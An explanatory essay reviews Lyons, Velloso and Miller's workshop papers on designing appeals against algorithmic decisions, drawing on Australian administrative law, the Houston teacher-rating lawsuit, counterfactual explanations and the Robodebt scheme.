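# The early workshop papers of Lyons, Velloso and Miller on contesting algorithmic decisions

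## What are these papers, and what problem do they take up?

Lenders, employers and courts use algorithms to help decide loan applications, hiring and sentencing. Someone who loses out may want to challenge the decision, and researchers use "contestation" to mean both the challenge and the process that handles it. In 2019 and 2020, three researchers at the University of Melbourne, Henrietta Lyons, Eduardo Velloso and Tim Miller, wrote two short papers on how to design such a process. They write from the perspective of the "decision subject", the person whom a decision affects.

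*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) proposed administrative law, the law that holds government bodies to account for their decisions about individuals, as a model for appeals against algorithms. Lyons, Velloso and Miller wrote the eight-page paper for a workshop on 9 November 2019 in Austin, Texas, at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. *Fair and Responsible AI* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2021) argued that the design of an appeal process, and not only its existence, affects how fair people find a decision. It went to a workshop in April 2020 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Both papers are dated 2021 because the authors only posted them online that February, but "the 2019 paper" and "the 2020 paper" are less confusing names because they reflect when the papers were written.

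Neither paper reports an experiment. The call for the 2020 CHI workshop, *Human-Centered Approach to Fair & Responsible AI*, asked for position papers of two to four pages, including references, and said that two organisers would review them. The 2019 paper acknowledges that it raises more questions than it answers. The 2020 paper has a sidebar of preliminary findings from a study of public submissions. The authors published the full study a year later. Apart from these findings, the 2020 paper's claims about how people react to appeals are based on other researchers' work.

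Lyons, who trained in law and worked in several Australian government departments and agencies, is the first author of both papers and shaped the 2019 one in particular. Velloso works on human-computer interaction, and Miller works on explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people.

### The Houston teachers

The 2019 paper opens with a lawsuit over teacher ratings in the Houston Independent School District. From 2011 to 2015 the district rated its teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Dividing the difference by its standard error gave an index, and a teacher whose index fell below −2 was placed in the lowest of five categories. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground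 for not renewing a contract and set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated the source code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could see it.

According to Lyons and colleagues, twelve teachers and their union "successfully argued in court" that this violated their constitutional right to due process, because they lacked the information to challenge the end of their contracts. But the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas did not rule that the right had been violated in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The school district had asked the judge to decide the case in its favour without a trial, and the judge agreed on every claim except procedural due process, which could still go to trial.

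The district settled in October 2017 without a trial, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The union's announcement, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, specifies that the ban holds for as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score, so a score that teachers could check might in principle come back.

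The figure of twelve is also wrong, since nine individual teachers joined the suit. The twelve were union members who, by the union president's count, had lost continuing contracts over low scores. All of them resigned, retired or took other posts before any termination proceedings.

The slip is understandable, because the judge wrote that the record "amply supports" the teachers' complaint and the union celebrated the ruling as a huge victory. The error barely weakens the 2019 paper, which uses Houston as an illustration rather than a precedent. The ruling would have limited value as a precedent because it is one magistrate judge's view at a preliminary stage.

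The judge's reasoning is more useful to a designer than the result. Texas law already gave a teacher facing dismissal a good deal of process: a representative, a hearing before an examiner, and the right to cross-examine witnesses and address the school board. But it gave the teacher no way to check the score. The judge relied on an older case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested because the laboratory no longer had them. A hearing about a test result is of little use to someone who cannot examine the test. The Houston district conceded that no teacher could reproduce a score, and the teachers' own expert also failed, despite having far better access to the code. The district did not audit the scores it bought.

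Even a proven mistake would have been hard to fix. The district told teachers that correcting one person's data meant paying to run the whole analysis again, which could change everyone else's results. The judge did not order SAS to disclose its code, concluding that if a public body's secret algorithm cannot meet minimum due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

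The teachers also argued that EVAAS was a bad measure of teaching because it was biased against some classrooms, volatile from year to year, and at odds with other measures. The district won on that point, since the constitutional test requires only that a policy be rational and lets governments use "blunt tools". Houston therefore supports a person who wants to know whether a score is correctly computed, but not one who accepts the arithmetic and denies that the score measures good teaching. An appeal process could easily allow the first kind of challenge while excluding the second.

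### Appeals that lead nowhere

Unlike the Houston teachers, who had a hearing but no information, the people in the 2019 paper's second case may have known well enough why a decision went against them, but they still made no progress. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, Sarah Myers West (2018) surveyed 519 social media users who had experienced content moderation, the removal of posts or suspension of accounts under a platform's rules. Most of the platforms allowed appeals. Lyons and colleagues report that 230 of the users appealed and 245 did not.

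Those who appealed had trouble at each step. Some platforms told them they could appeal but gave no instructions. Others took the complaint but never answered, or answered without resolving anything. Users also complained that they could not reach a human. Among the 245 who did not appeal, some did not know how to and some expected no reply.

More respondents stayed silent than complained, and the process itself caused at least some of that silence. A platform that judged its appeals process by the number of appeals it received would count these people as satisfied.

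Everyone in the survey had already experienced moderation, so its results can't be generalized to all users. Moderation also mixes human and automated review, as Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) note in *Conceptualising Contestability*, their later study of the public submissions. The complaints are therefore more about bad appeals than about algorithms. This matters little for the 2020 paper, which uses the survey as a sign that offering an appeal is not enough, since missing instructions and unanswered letters would spoil an appeal against a human official just as much.

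### What the rules asked for

By 2019 several official documents said that people should be able to challenge automated decisions, but only the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had the force of law. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. There are exceptions, for instance where the person consents or where a contract requires such a decision. In these cases Article 22(3) gives them the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view, and to contest the decision.

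The word "solely" leaves many decisions uncovered. In Houston, for example, a school board formally ended the contracts, so a lawyer could argue that a similar decision in Europe was not solely automated. According to the summary by Lyons and colleagues in the study of submissions, official guidance interprets the right to contest as an internal review by the organisation that made the decision. The guidance does not specify how to carry out the review.

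The other documents were voluntary. The European Commission's expert group on AI included the ability to contest decisions and seek "effective redress" against them in the procedural side of fairness. Under the OECD's principles, AI systems should be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge their outcomes. Australia's was the first such framework, as far as the authors knew, to make contestability a principle in its own right.

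The wording of that Australian principle, number 7 of eight, changed between the draft that the government put out for comment in April 2019 and the final version:

| | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | an algorithm "impacts a person" | an AI system "significantly impacts" a person, community, group or environment |
| What it asks for | there "must be an efficient process" | there "should be a timely process" |
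| Who can challenge | "that person" | "people" |

The final version of the principle covers more kinds of harm and no longer limits the challenge to the one person affected. It also sets a higher threshold and replaces "must" with "should", though the change in wording mostly affects tone because the framework is voluntary. Neither version specifies who hears the challenge, what the challenger may see, or what happens if the challenge succeeds. The toolkit that came with the draft listed "recourse mechanisms" but described them as avenues for appeal, which gives designers no further guidance.

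In the 2020 paper, Lyons and colleagues say that none of these documents explains how to design an AI system so that people can contest its decisions. Both papers address this gap.

The Australian principle imposes no legal duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening Article 22, but by early 2026 a draft compromise among the member states had dropped that proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the European digital-rights group EDRi.

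### Contestability and contestation

"Contestability" already had a meaning in design research when Lyons, Velloso and Miller took up the subject. Tad Hirsch and colleagues had used it in 2017 for a system that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy. They worried that managers might use the output as a blunt assessment tool, and wanted therapists to be able to correct its errors and record their disagreement. They suggested four strategies:

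- test the model to make it more accurate;
- make its output legible, with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace a result back;
- train the people who use it;
- keep monitoring it for systemic faults.

Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, developed a similar idea for professionals who rely on algorithms. In both cases an expert questions the system while using it, which should lead to better decisions.

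The 2019 paper distinguishes this from "designing for contestation", which aims to give decision subjects the means to appeal, either by providing enough information for a meaningful challenge or by ensuring that an effective appeal process exists. Decision subjects need not interact with the algorithm, and Lyons and colleagues add that for some decisions it may be inappropriate to let them. A dismissed teacher, for example, needs reasons for the decision and someone to take an objection to, rather than a slider that adjusts the model.

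I would not be surprised by pushback

 at the workshop itself, since Hirsch had co-written the paper that introduced it, with Vaccaro, Karahalios and colleagues (2019), in *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems*. The line is also less clean than the 2019 paper makes it. Hirsch's therapists are experts using a system, but the system is judging them, so they are decision subjects too, as Lyons and colleagues acknowledge in the study of submissions. Nor did the authors keep to their own vocabulary. In the 2020 paper they write of "designing for contestability" and mean appeals by decision subjects. The distinction between the two activities survives the muddle over words: helping a professional to argue with a tool is a different job from helping an outsider to appeal against its result.

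Earlier work had also borrowed from existing appeal systems. In a 2017 workshop paper, *Algorithmic Appeals*, Kristen Vaccaro and Karrie Karahalios examined how people get decisions reviewed in the courts, credit scoring and insurance claims, and what difficulties an algorithmic version of these appeals would meet. According to the 2019 paper, they had already argued that people must understand a decision to contest it, but that understanding is not enough without a system that supports the appeal. Lyons, Velloso and Miller add a different model, administrative law, and a table that turns its features into questions for designers.

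A more demanding proposal came from the legal scholarship on Article 22. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, asked whether the right to human intervention covers only fully automated decisions or also those that an algorithm effectively shapes, the same problem that arose in Houston. Almada also warned that people may lack the information to use the right, and that the person who intervenes may introduce new biases. Almada proposed "contestability by design", which holds that developers should treat the means of contesting a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life and involve the people the system will affect in its design, so that fewer decisions need contesting.

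Houston shows why the timing matters. The district had bought a system whose code it could not inspect, and correcting one score could change every other score. No appeal process added afterwards could have corrected a single teacher's score at a reasonable cost. The 2019 paper cites Almada as a source of ideas, but it starts instead from a legal system that Australia has spent some forty years refining for challenges to human officials.

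## What does Australian administrative law offer a designer of appeals?

Officers in Australian government departments apply Parliament's laws when they decide who receives a welfare payment, a visa or a licence. Administrative law lets people challenge those decisions. Lyons and colleagues take it as their model because officials and algorithms both decide "behind closed doors". The person affected sees the result but little of the process, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account and may damage public trust.

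Lyons, Velloso and Miller chose Australia partly because they live there and Lyons knew the system, which they regard as comprehensive and well designed. Its forty years of refinement count for less with algorithms because, according to *Computer says no*, a paper from an Australian seminar on public law, the system's architects had human policy makers and bureaucrats in mind. Still, many of the ways an appeal can fail don't depend on whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. For example, nobody tells the person affected about the decision, gives reasons for it or answers the complaint. Administrative lawyers' experience with these failures should apply quite well to algorithms.

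### A system with three parts

Lyons and colleagues divide Australian administrative law into three parts. Freedom of information rules let people find out what the government has done. Bodies such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman and royal commissions investigate the government's conduct. People can also ask for a review of a decision that affects them, either by the agency that made it or by an outside body.

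The 2019 paper draws mostly on individual review, but Lyons and colleagues stress that the parts of administrative law work together, because individual appeals can miss patterns across cases. Suppose an algorithm refuses 12% of applicants from one suburb and 8% of otherwise similar applicants from another. No single refusal would look strange, and people who appeal see only their own. An investigator who can compare thousands of files might find the pattern. For algorithms, Lyons and colleagues suggest audits, in which third parties measure a system's performance against predefined goals such as fairness. Winning an appeal also doesn't necessarily fix the system. Lyons and colleagues later noted that a tribunal overturned individual debts under Robodebt, an automated welfare-debt scheme, while the scheme continued.

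Access to information matters at an earlier stage, since people can't object to the use of an algorithm they don't know about. In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the OAIC, Australia's information regulator, recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions for which they use automation, with examples that the public can understand.

### The seven features

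The core of the 2019 paper is a table that pairs seven features of administrative law with questions for designers. In shortened form:

| Feature of administrative law | Questions for a designer |
|---|---|
| Only some decisions are open to review, and only people with "standing", such as those a decision affects, can ask for it | Who can contest, and which decisions? |
| Best practice is to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let them respond, which helps to ensure a "fair hearing" | Is a fair hearing necessary, and what process would provide one? |
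| The person receives notice of the decision and of how to start a review | How will people hear of a decision and their options? What should the interface look like? |
| A person with standing can request a statement of reasons | What would this look like for an algorithm? What do people need to know, and what if the algorithm is a "black box"? |
| Review can be internal, external or judicial | Which types will be available? Will a human or an algorithm carry out an internal review, and would an algorithm just repeat the decision? |
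| Each reviewer can examine only certain things | Can people contest only the output, or also the inputs, the training data, the decision rules and the way developers derived the model? |
| Remedies depend on the reviewer | Can someone make a new decision, and how? Can it leave out an input used in error? |

In a hypothetical case, a woman with an income of 25,000 applies for a benefit open to people with incomes below 40,000. A clerk swaps two digits and enters 52,000, so the agency's software refuses the claim.

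She has standing because the refusal affects her directly, but the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the external reviewer that the 2019 paper describes, could review a decision only where a statute gave it that power. A private lender may have no such statute and would then have to decide for itself which decisions people can challenge. It's also unclear who else should be able to complain. If the same fault had spoiled hundreds of claims, a narrow standing rule would leave each person to discover it alone. Some of the public submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied in 2021 proposed class actions, and Victoria's information commissioner suggested that people whom an algorithm might affect in the future should also be able to contest it.

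**Fair hearing.** If the agency had warned her that it was about to refuse her because her income was 52,000, she could have sent a payslip and never needed an appeal. This may be the most useful of the seven features for a simple factual error. It is also easy to leave out, because agencies often automate to decide quickly, and a warning means waiting for a reply.

**Notice.** An applicant who gets no warning depends on the refusal letter. It has to tell her that she can seek a review and how to start one. Some of the social media platforms in West's survey failed to do this.

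A **statement of reasons** should contain the findings on important questions of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision. Here the finding is that her income is 52,000, the evidence is the entry on her file, and the reason is that 52,000 exceeds the limit. She would spot the mistake in the first line. Software that applies a fixed rule could print all of this. Lyons and colleagues doubt that a black-box system, or the person using it, could easily produce the same information.

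The usual first step is internal merits review, in which the agency looks at its own decision again. An algorithm or a human reviewing only the same file would refuse the claim again, because 52,000 is still more than 40,000. The claimant needs a reviewer who compares the file with her payslip, which matters more than whether the reviewer is a human or an algorithm.

A merits reviewer asks whether the decision was right on the facts, the law and the policy, and so could find that the applicant's income is 25,000. A court on judicial review asks only whether the decision-making process was lawful. The two can overlap because some factual mistakes are also legal ones. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court returns complaint to information commissioner due to procedural unfairness* reports a case in which Australia's information commissioner conceded that a delegate had based a decision on a fact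 that did not exist. The applicant in the example might be able to make a similar argument about the 52,000 figure.

**Remedies.** A merits reviewer could grant her the benefit, but a court would have to order the agency to decide again, as the information commissioner accepted should happen in the complaint case. The 2019 paper's question about leaving out a mistaken input doesn't help her, because an income test needs an income figure. She needs the agency to correct it. Leaving out an input makes more sense when the decision maker should never have used it, as with an applicant's race. The table also has no question about the months she spent without payments, though many of the submissions in the 2021 study asked for redress such as compensation or the reversal of a decision's effects.

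### What a counterfactual explanation lets her contest

Lyons and colleagues thought that research on explainable AI might supply a substitute for the statement of reasons. One candidate was the counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what change in the inputs would have changed the result. According to Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, an algorithm usually finds one by searching for a version of the original input that stays as similar as possible but flips the output. The search takes little computation, and nobody has to understand the inside of the model. Lyons and colleagues wrote in the 2019 paper that, depending on what a person wants to contest, understanding an algorithm's internal logic "may not even be required".

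In the example, the explanation might be "you would have qualified with income below 40,000". The applicant knows that she earns 25,000, so she can tell that something has gone wrong and roughly where. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. The counterfactual plus her own knowledge should be enough to trigger a review, but she would need proof of her income to overturn the decision.

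She was lucky with the wording, though. An equally accurate explanation would be that she would have qualified with an income a little over 12,000 lower, because the software starts from the recorded 52,000. She would subtract 12,000 from her real income, conclude that the limit was about 13,000, and probably give up. This phrasing is plausible, as Huang and Grote's own example is a loan that the lender would have approved if income were $5,000 higher.

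Most decisions also have more than one true counterfactual. If the income limit rose with family size, the software might tell her that she would have qualified with two more children, which is true but hides the error. Huang and Grote point out that the counterfactuals people need to challenge a decision differ from those they need for "recourse", the researchers' term for doing better next time. Advice on recourse treats the decision as correct and concentrates on things people can change. Someone who suspects racial discrimination needs to know what would have happened if their race, which they can't change, had been different. A decision maker that chooses which counterfactuals to release can favour those that suit it.

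Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data. A simpler solution is to show people the data. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) recommends that decision makers tell people what personal information they used and let them try other inputs in the model. Huang and Grote also propose allowing a limited number of such queries. With both measures, the applicant would see the 52,000, enter 25,000 and watch the refusal change to an approval.

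Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a formal argument, in which *d* is the decision rule, *x̃* is the recorded value and *x* is the true one. In the example, *d*(*x̃*) = *d*(52,000) = refuse and *d*(*x*) = *d*(25,000) = grant. If the rule is sound and she can prove that *x* is the true value, then the refusal was wrong by the agency's own standard. Assuming the rule is sound helps her, because the agency could reject her argument only by doubting its own rule.

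Because of the same assumption, this kind of evidence won't help someone who thinks the limit is unfair. The applicant learns from the counterfactual that the limit is 40,000, but not who chose that figure, why they chose it, or whether a decent society would set it at 60,000. If Parliament wrote the limit into a statute, a reviewer would have to apply it anyway, so her complaint is one for politicians.

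Training data is a separate problem, though not for a fixed income rule, which has none. If the agency had instead trained a model on past claims, and the model had learned to refuse most people with incomes above 40,000, a counterfactual would reveal the cut-off but not whether the past claims were biased. The counterfactual might also show that the model treats incomes of 39,900 and 40,100 differently, which could look arbitrary. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if similar people should get the same decision, such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case, and the error may be in the other person's decision.

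They suggest two other kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a decision. One is relevant information that the model never considered. The other is disagreement among several models trained by the same process and about equally accurate. Suppose seven out of ten models refuse a claim and three grant it. Whichever answer is correct, at least three models are wrong, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person, provided the recorded facts are right. An agency might find it awkward to defend a refusal on those odds, but a claimant could hardly produce the figure without the agency's cooperation.

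By 2021, Lyons and colleagues had become more cautious about counterfactuals. In their study of the submissions, they warned that these explanations are unlikely to give a person enough information to contest a decision in court, citing *Closer to the Machine*, an e-book from Victoria's information commissioner (OVIC). This was more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since the 2019 remark was conditional and not specifically about courts. The warning fits the worked example, because a court would want to know whether the agency had the legal power to decide and followed the proper process, and a sentence about income would not answer either question. They also worried that a decision maker could word an explanation to discourage challenges, and they left open whether an explanation that helps someone decide whether to appeal is enough for the review that follows.

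### What people want to know

The 2019 paper called for research into the information people need for a meaningful challenge. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term visitors. Each read an invented letter in which their city accused them of letting their home illegally, mentioned a penalty of up to 21,750 euros and disclosed that it used an AI system. The researchers modelled the system on one that Amsterdam had planned but not deployed. Participants then saw an information sheet about the system that listed the features that had raised their risk score, such as their street code (+3.87) and whether the report against them was anonymous (+2.5).

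All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of features did not explain this. One complained that it was only a probability and said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision to check whether they had broken a rule. What they asked for is close to what a statement of reasons contains. Explainable AI tends to produce something closer to a list of numerical weights, which was a poor substitute for these participants.

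How much more information participants wanted depended on their situation and their knowledge of AI. Those who imagined that they had a licence expected to clear up the matter by showing it. Proving that you never rented out your home is much harder, and this was the only scenario in which some participants began to question the algorithm itself. Those who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they didn't see how they could use the information. Those with moderate knowledge asked about the data, and people who had worked on AI fairness wanted to examine the model and its development. Yurrita and colleagues suggest giving information in layers, with a short account of the person's own case first and the technical detail available to anyone who wants it.

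One participant proposed that the city contact people and discuss the reasons with them before it sends any warning, much the same as the fair hearing in the 2019 table. Many wanted an independent third party to help them, preferably one who understood both law and data science. Several thought a challenge to the algorithm itself would work better if the people it had wrongly flagged acted together.

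The sample was small, with 21 participants, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Sixteen rented out homes in the Netherlands or Spain. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, and some raised concerns about the algorithm only after reading it. People who get a real letter might therefore ask even less about the system than these participants did. The demand for plain reasons seems the safer finding because it didn't vary with participants' knowledge of AI.

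### An unfinished framework

Lyons and colleagues call their framework a draft. Lyons chose the seven features informally, from her own experience, by asking whether each one helps or limits a person who wants to contest a decision. The questions came from brainstorming about those features. Lyons and colleagues expected others to add to the list. They accepted that some of the features may not suit algorithms and that many algorithmic decisions may need something much simpler. They also studied only Australia, and the law differs elsewhere. In the United States, for instance, the counterpart of Australia's fair hearing is a constitutional right to due process.

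The informal method probably did little harm to the list of features, which are standard parts of the Australian system. It is a bigger problem for the questions, because brainstorming provides no way to tell which ones are missing. For example, none of the questions is about how long an appeal should take or what it should cost, though either could stop someone on a low income from appealing.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller planned to refine the framework by interviewing experts, formally analysing its features and drawing on other appeal systems. They do not appear to have published this fuller version. Their 2021 study comes closest, but it applied a formal method, thematic analysis, to 65 public submissions on Australia's AI principles instead of to administrative law. It sets out how contestation could work, starting with policy choices about who can contest what and then going from notice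 and an explanation to a review and a new decision.

Much of this matches the 2019 table, but that is weak confirmation because many of the submissions proposed the review processes that Australia already uses for human decisions. Lyons and colleagues wondered whether the writers had chosen these processes out of familiarity. The three then turned to experiments. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review over Algorithmic Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) reports an online study of why people prefer a human reviewer.

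## Does the administrative-law model work when the decision is automated?

Robodebt is an unusually direct test of the model because it happened in Australia, under the review system that the 2019 paper recommends. From mid-2016, the welfare agency Centrelink used software to compare the income people reported while on benefits with their tax records. If the two differed, the software could raise a debt.

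The main fault was in the arithmetic. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. If someone didn't send in payslips, the software spread the annual total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a man earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims a benefit for the other half. He earns nothing while on the benefit, but his average income is 1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200, the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid him by 400 in each of 13 fortnights. He gets a bill for 5,200 that he doesn't owe. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and the departments already held data showing that many of their clients' incomes weren't steady.

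Centrelink's letters left the recipient to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from six or more years earlier, although the law required the government to prove it. Centrelink had handled about 20,000 income discrepancies a year when it checked them manually, but with automation it issued 20,000 notices a week, according to Huggins's *Addressing Disconnection*, a 2021 article on automation and Australian administrative law. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion.

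### Why successful appeals did not stop it

People with a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In 2017 the tribunal found that debts raised in this way were not legally enforceable. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, later admitted that she had never read the ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission later found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunal's decisions and went on averaging. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, but the government never appealed, so a person with a new debt had no easy way to learn that others had already successfully challenged the same argument.

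The scheme ended only after it reached the courts. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. Days later, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court made orders, agreed to by both sides, declaring the automated debt decision irrational and therefore unlawful (AUSPUBLAW, *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State*, 2021). In 2021 the judge who approved a class-action settlement wrote that the Commonwealth could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal, or by appealing so that a court could settle the question (quoted in Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Learning from merits review*).

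In their 2021 study, Lyons and colleagues concluded that contestation should be the "last line of defence". They argued that it is better to design a system lawfully from the start and consult the people it will affect. They also warned that governments can use appeals as an excuse for careless design. They credit the class action with forcing the government to concede, but *Amato* was probably a large part of the reason. If so, an individual challenge eventually affected the whole scheme through judicial review, after more than three years of debts.

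A defender of the 2019 paper could reply that it had already suggested audits for the systemic faults that individual appeals miss. Lyons and colleagues wrote it before the scheme collapsed, for a workshop held ten days before the government's announcement.

The reply is only partly right, because in Robodebt the individual appeals did reveal the fault. A tribunal member could see from one file that an average proves nothing about a particular fortnight, but there was no way to apply that finding to the software. The 2019 table omits this problem, since its row on remedies covers what the person can get but not what must happen to the system after the person wins.

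Audits would not necessarily have helped either. An auditor who checked whether the software calculated averages correctly would have passed it. Outside investigators did examine the scheme, with the Ombudsman reporting in 2017 and 2019 and a Senate committee holding inquiries, but the debts continued. In a passage reproduced by Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and called the ineffectiveness of the tribunal, the Ombudsman and other checks disheartening. A list of design questions can do little about officials who conceal legal problems.

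The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agencies identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to the attention of senior officials. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-instance decisions on social security. For automation in general, it asked for a clear path to review, a plain explanation of the process on departmental websites, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms.

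It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The recommendation mentions technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability, but not lawfulness, which was the central problem with Robodebt. An auditor checking for fairness would probably still have noticed that people were repaying money they didn't owe.

### Three places where the law assumes a human

Huggins argues that some legal rules don't fit automated decisions at all, which is a more fundamental problem than officials ignoring rulings. She describes three mismatches.

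One difficulty is translating statutes into code. Programmers have to use instructions with fixed meanings to express laws whose meaning depends on context, on other provisions and often on somebody's judgement. They also have to keep up with changes to the law. Parliament amended the Social Security Act about once a month between 2013 and 2017. Australian courts don't defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a programmer has to anticipate how a judge would interpret it. The agency can't ask a judge beforehand, because the constitution lets federal courts decide only actual disputes about someone's rights or duties. By the time a court can rule that the code is wrong, the software may have made thousands of decisions.

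Huggins uses Robodebt as her main example, but it does not fit well with the claim that meaning gets lost in coding. The averaging was a policy choice, and the software seems to have implemented it correctly. Robodebt is better evidence for her point about scale.

The second mismatch is about what counts as a decision. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. In December 2014 a tax official typed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter saying the tax office would accept $839,115.43, "inclusive" of interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid. Eight months later the tax office told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed the interest.

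In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court ruled against him. The two judges held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had not decided to waive the interest, so the letter did not express a decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision should change as the way governments make decisions changes. The High Court refused to hear an appeal.

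This could put some automated outcomes beyond judicial review under the main statute, because that statute covers "decisions". Agencies would then have what other scholars, cited by Huggins, call a "perverse incentive" to automate fully. It also adds the question of whether there is a decision at all to the first row of the 2019 table, which covers only which decisions people can contest.

The danger is probably smaller than it sounds, because many statutes already treat a computer's decision as an official's. Drafting guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) describes the usual form, in which the law deems a named person, such as the minister or the head of the department, to have made the decision. *Amato*, which came after *Pintarich*, also ended with a declaration against an automated debt, although the government consented, so the parties did not have to argue the point.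 The gap remains widest in cases like Pintarich's, where software sends something that looks like a decision and no statute deems a person to have made it.

The rule against bias is the third mismatch. To prove actual bias, a person must show that the decision maker had a closed mind. For apprehended bias, it's enough that a fair-minded observer might think so. Neither test fits software, which has no mind. The programmer may be too far removed from the decision for their bias to count, and an official who habitually trusts the computer is only predisposed to agree with it, which the law allows. Evidence is also hard to get. Australia's electoral commission, for example, successfully refused a freedom of information request for its vote-counting code.

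Even a successful bias claim usually leads only to a new decision by someone else, with nothing to make the agency repair the software. Huggins sees more promise in arguing that a decision is unreasonable, as in *Amato*, but courts treat that as a last resort. Her argument is strongest for judicial review. A merits reviewer doesn't need to prove anything about the first decision maker's mind, because the reviewer can decide again.

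### Can existing law absorb the new tools?

Huggins cites an opposing view from the United States, where Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that government use of machine learning "can comfortably fit within" the ordinary limits of administrative and constitutional law. Marion Oswald similarly argued that in England the duties to give reasons and to consider only relevant matters could apply to algorithms. Huggins accepts that well-designed systems may comply with existing law.

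Part of the disagreement comes from differences in national law. American courts in 2017 still deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes, a doctrine that Australia never adopted and that the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The rest depends on whether a rule concerns the decision or the decision-maker's mind. Rules on evidence and relevance can be applied to an automated system's output, but rules on bias and mental process would need some rewriting first.

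Robodebt gives the optimists more support than one might expect. The scheme could be found unlawful under ordinary law because the debts lacked evidence and the government had reversed the burden of proof. Tribunal members recognised this within a year or so, without any new doctrine for algorithms. The failure was in how the government responded to their findings.

Huggins would change both the doctrine and the legislation. She suggests that an independent body examine systems before launch, that developers record the legal basis of their coding choices, and that Australia adopt protections like those in the GDPR. Under such rules, an official would have had to review each Robodebt notice before it went out. At 20,000 notices a week, the review could easily have become a formality, a risk Huggins raises.

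### Companies, and people who never appeal

Applying the Australian model to a private lender or employer poses a more basic problem, because the model depends on statutes that give people standing, require reasons and create an outside tribunal. A company that copies the 2019 table can offer notice, an explanation and an internal review, but it can't give itself an independent tribunal with power to overrule it. It may also see little reason to want one, beyond protecting its reputation.

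Australia's Law Council suggested one way round this in the submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied. People would complain first to the company, then to an independent regulator. This follows the same order as the public system, but Parliament would have to give the regulator its powers. Adobe objected in its submission that even internal reviews could burden small businesses.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban address a similar problem in *The Right to Contest AI*, a 2021 law review article. They also start from public law, specifically the American tradition of due process, and argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They classify contestation schemes by whether the law sets precise rules or loose standards, and by whether it only prescribes a procedure or also grants substantive rights. Their examples include American laws on disputed credit-card charges and copyright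 takedowns, both of which make private companies handle complaints.

This fills a gap in the 2019 paper, whose questions are nearly all about procedure. A bank could answer all of them and still keep a rule under which the customer almost never wins. The 2019 table is more useful for designing the steps of an appeal, while Kaminski and Urban's scheme is better for a legislator deciding how much to leave to the company.

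*Challenging the Machine* describes an American workshop in January 2024 at which Susan Landau and colleagues addressed the government side. Like Lyons, Velloso and Miller, they wanted to turn a general principle into guidance that agencies could use. They also treat individual challenges as a way to discover systemic errors, but Australian officials failed to use the tribunal's rulings this way.

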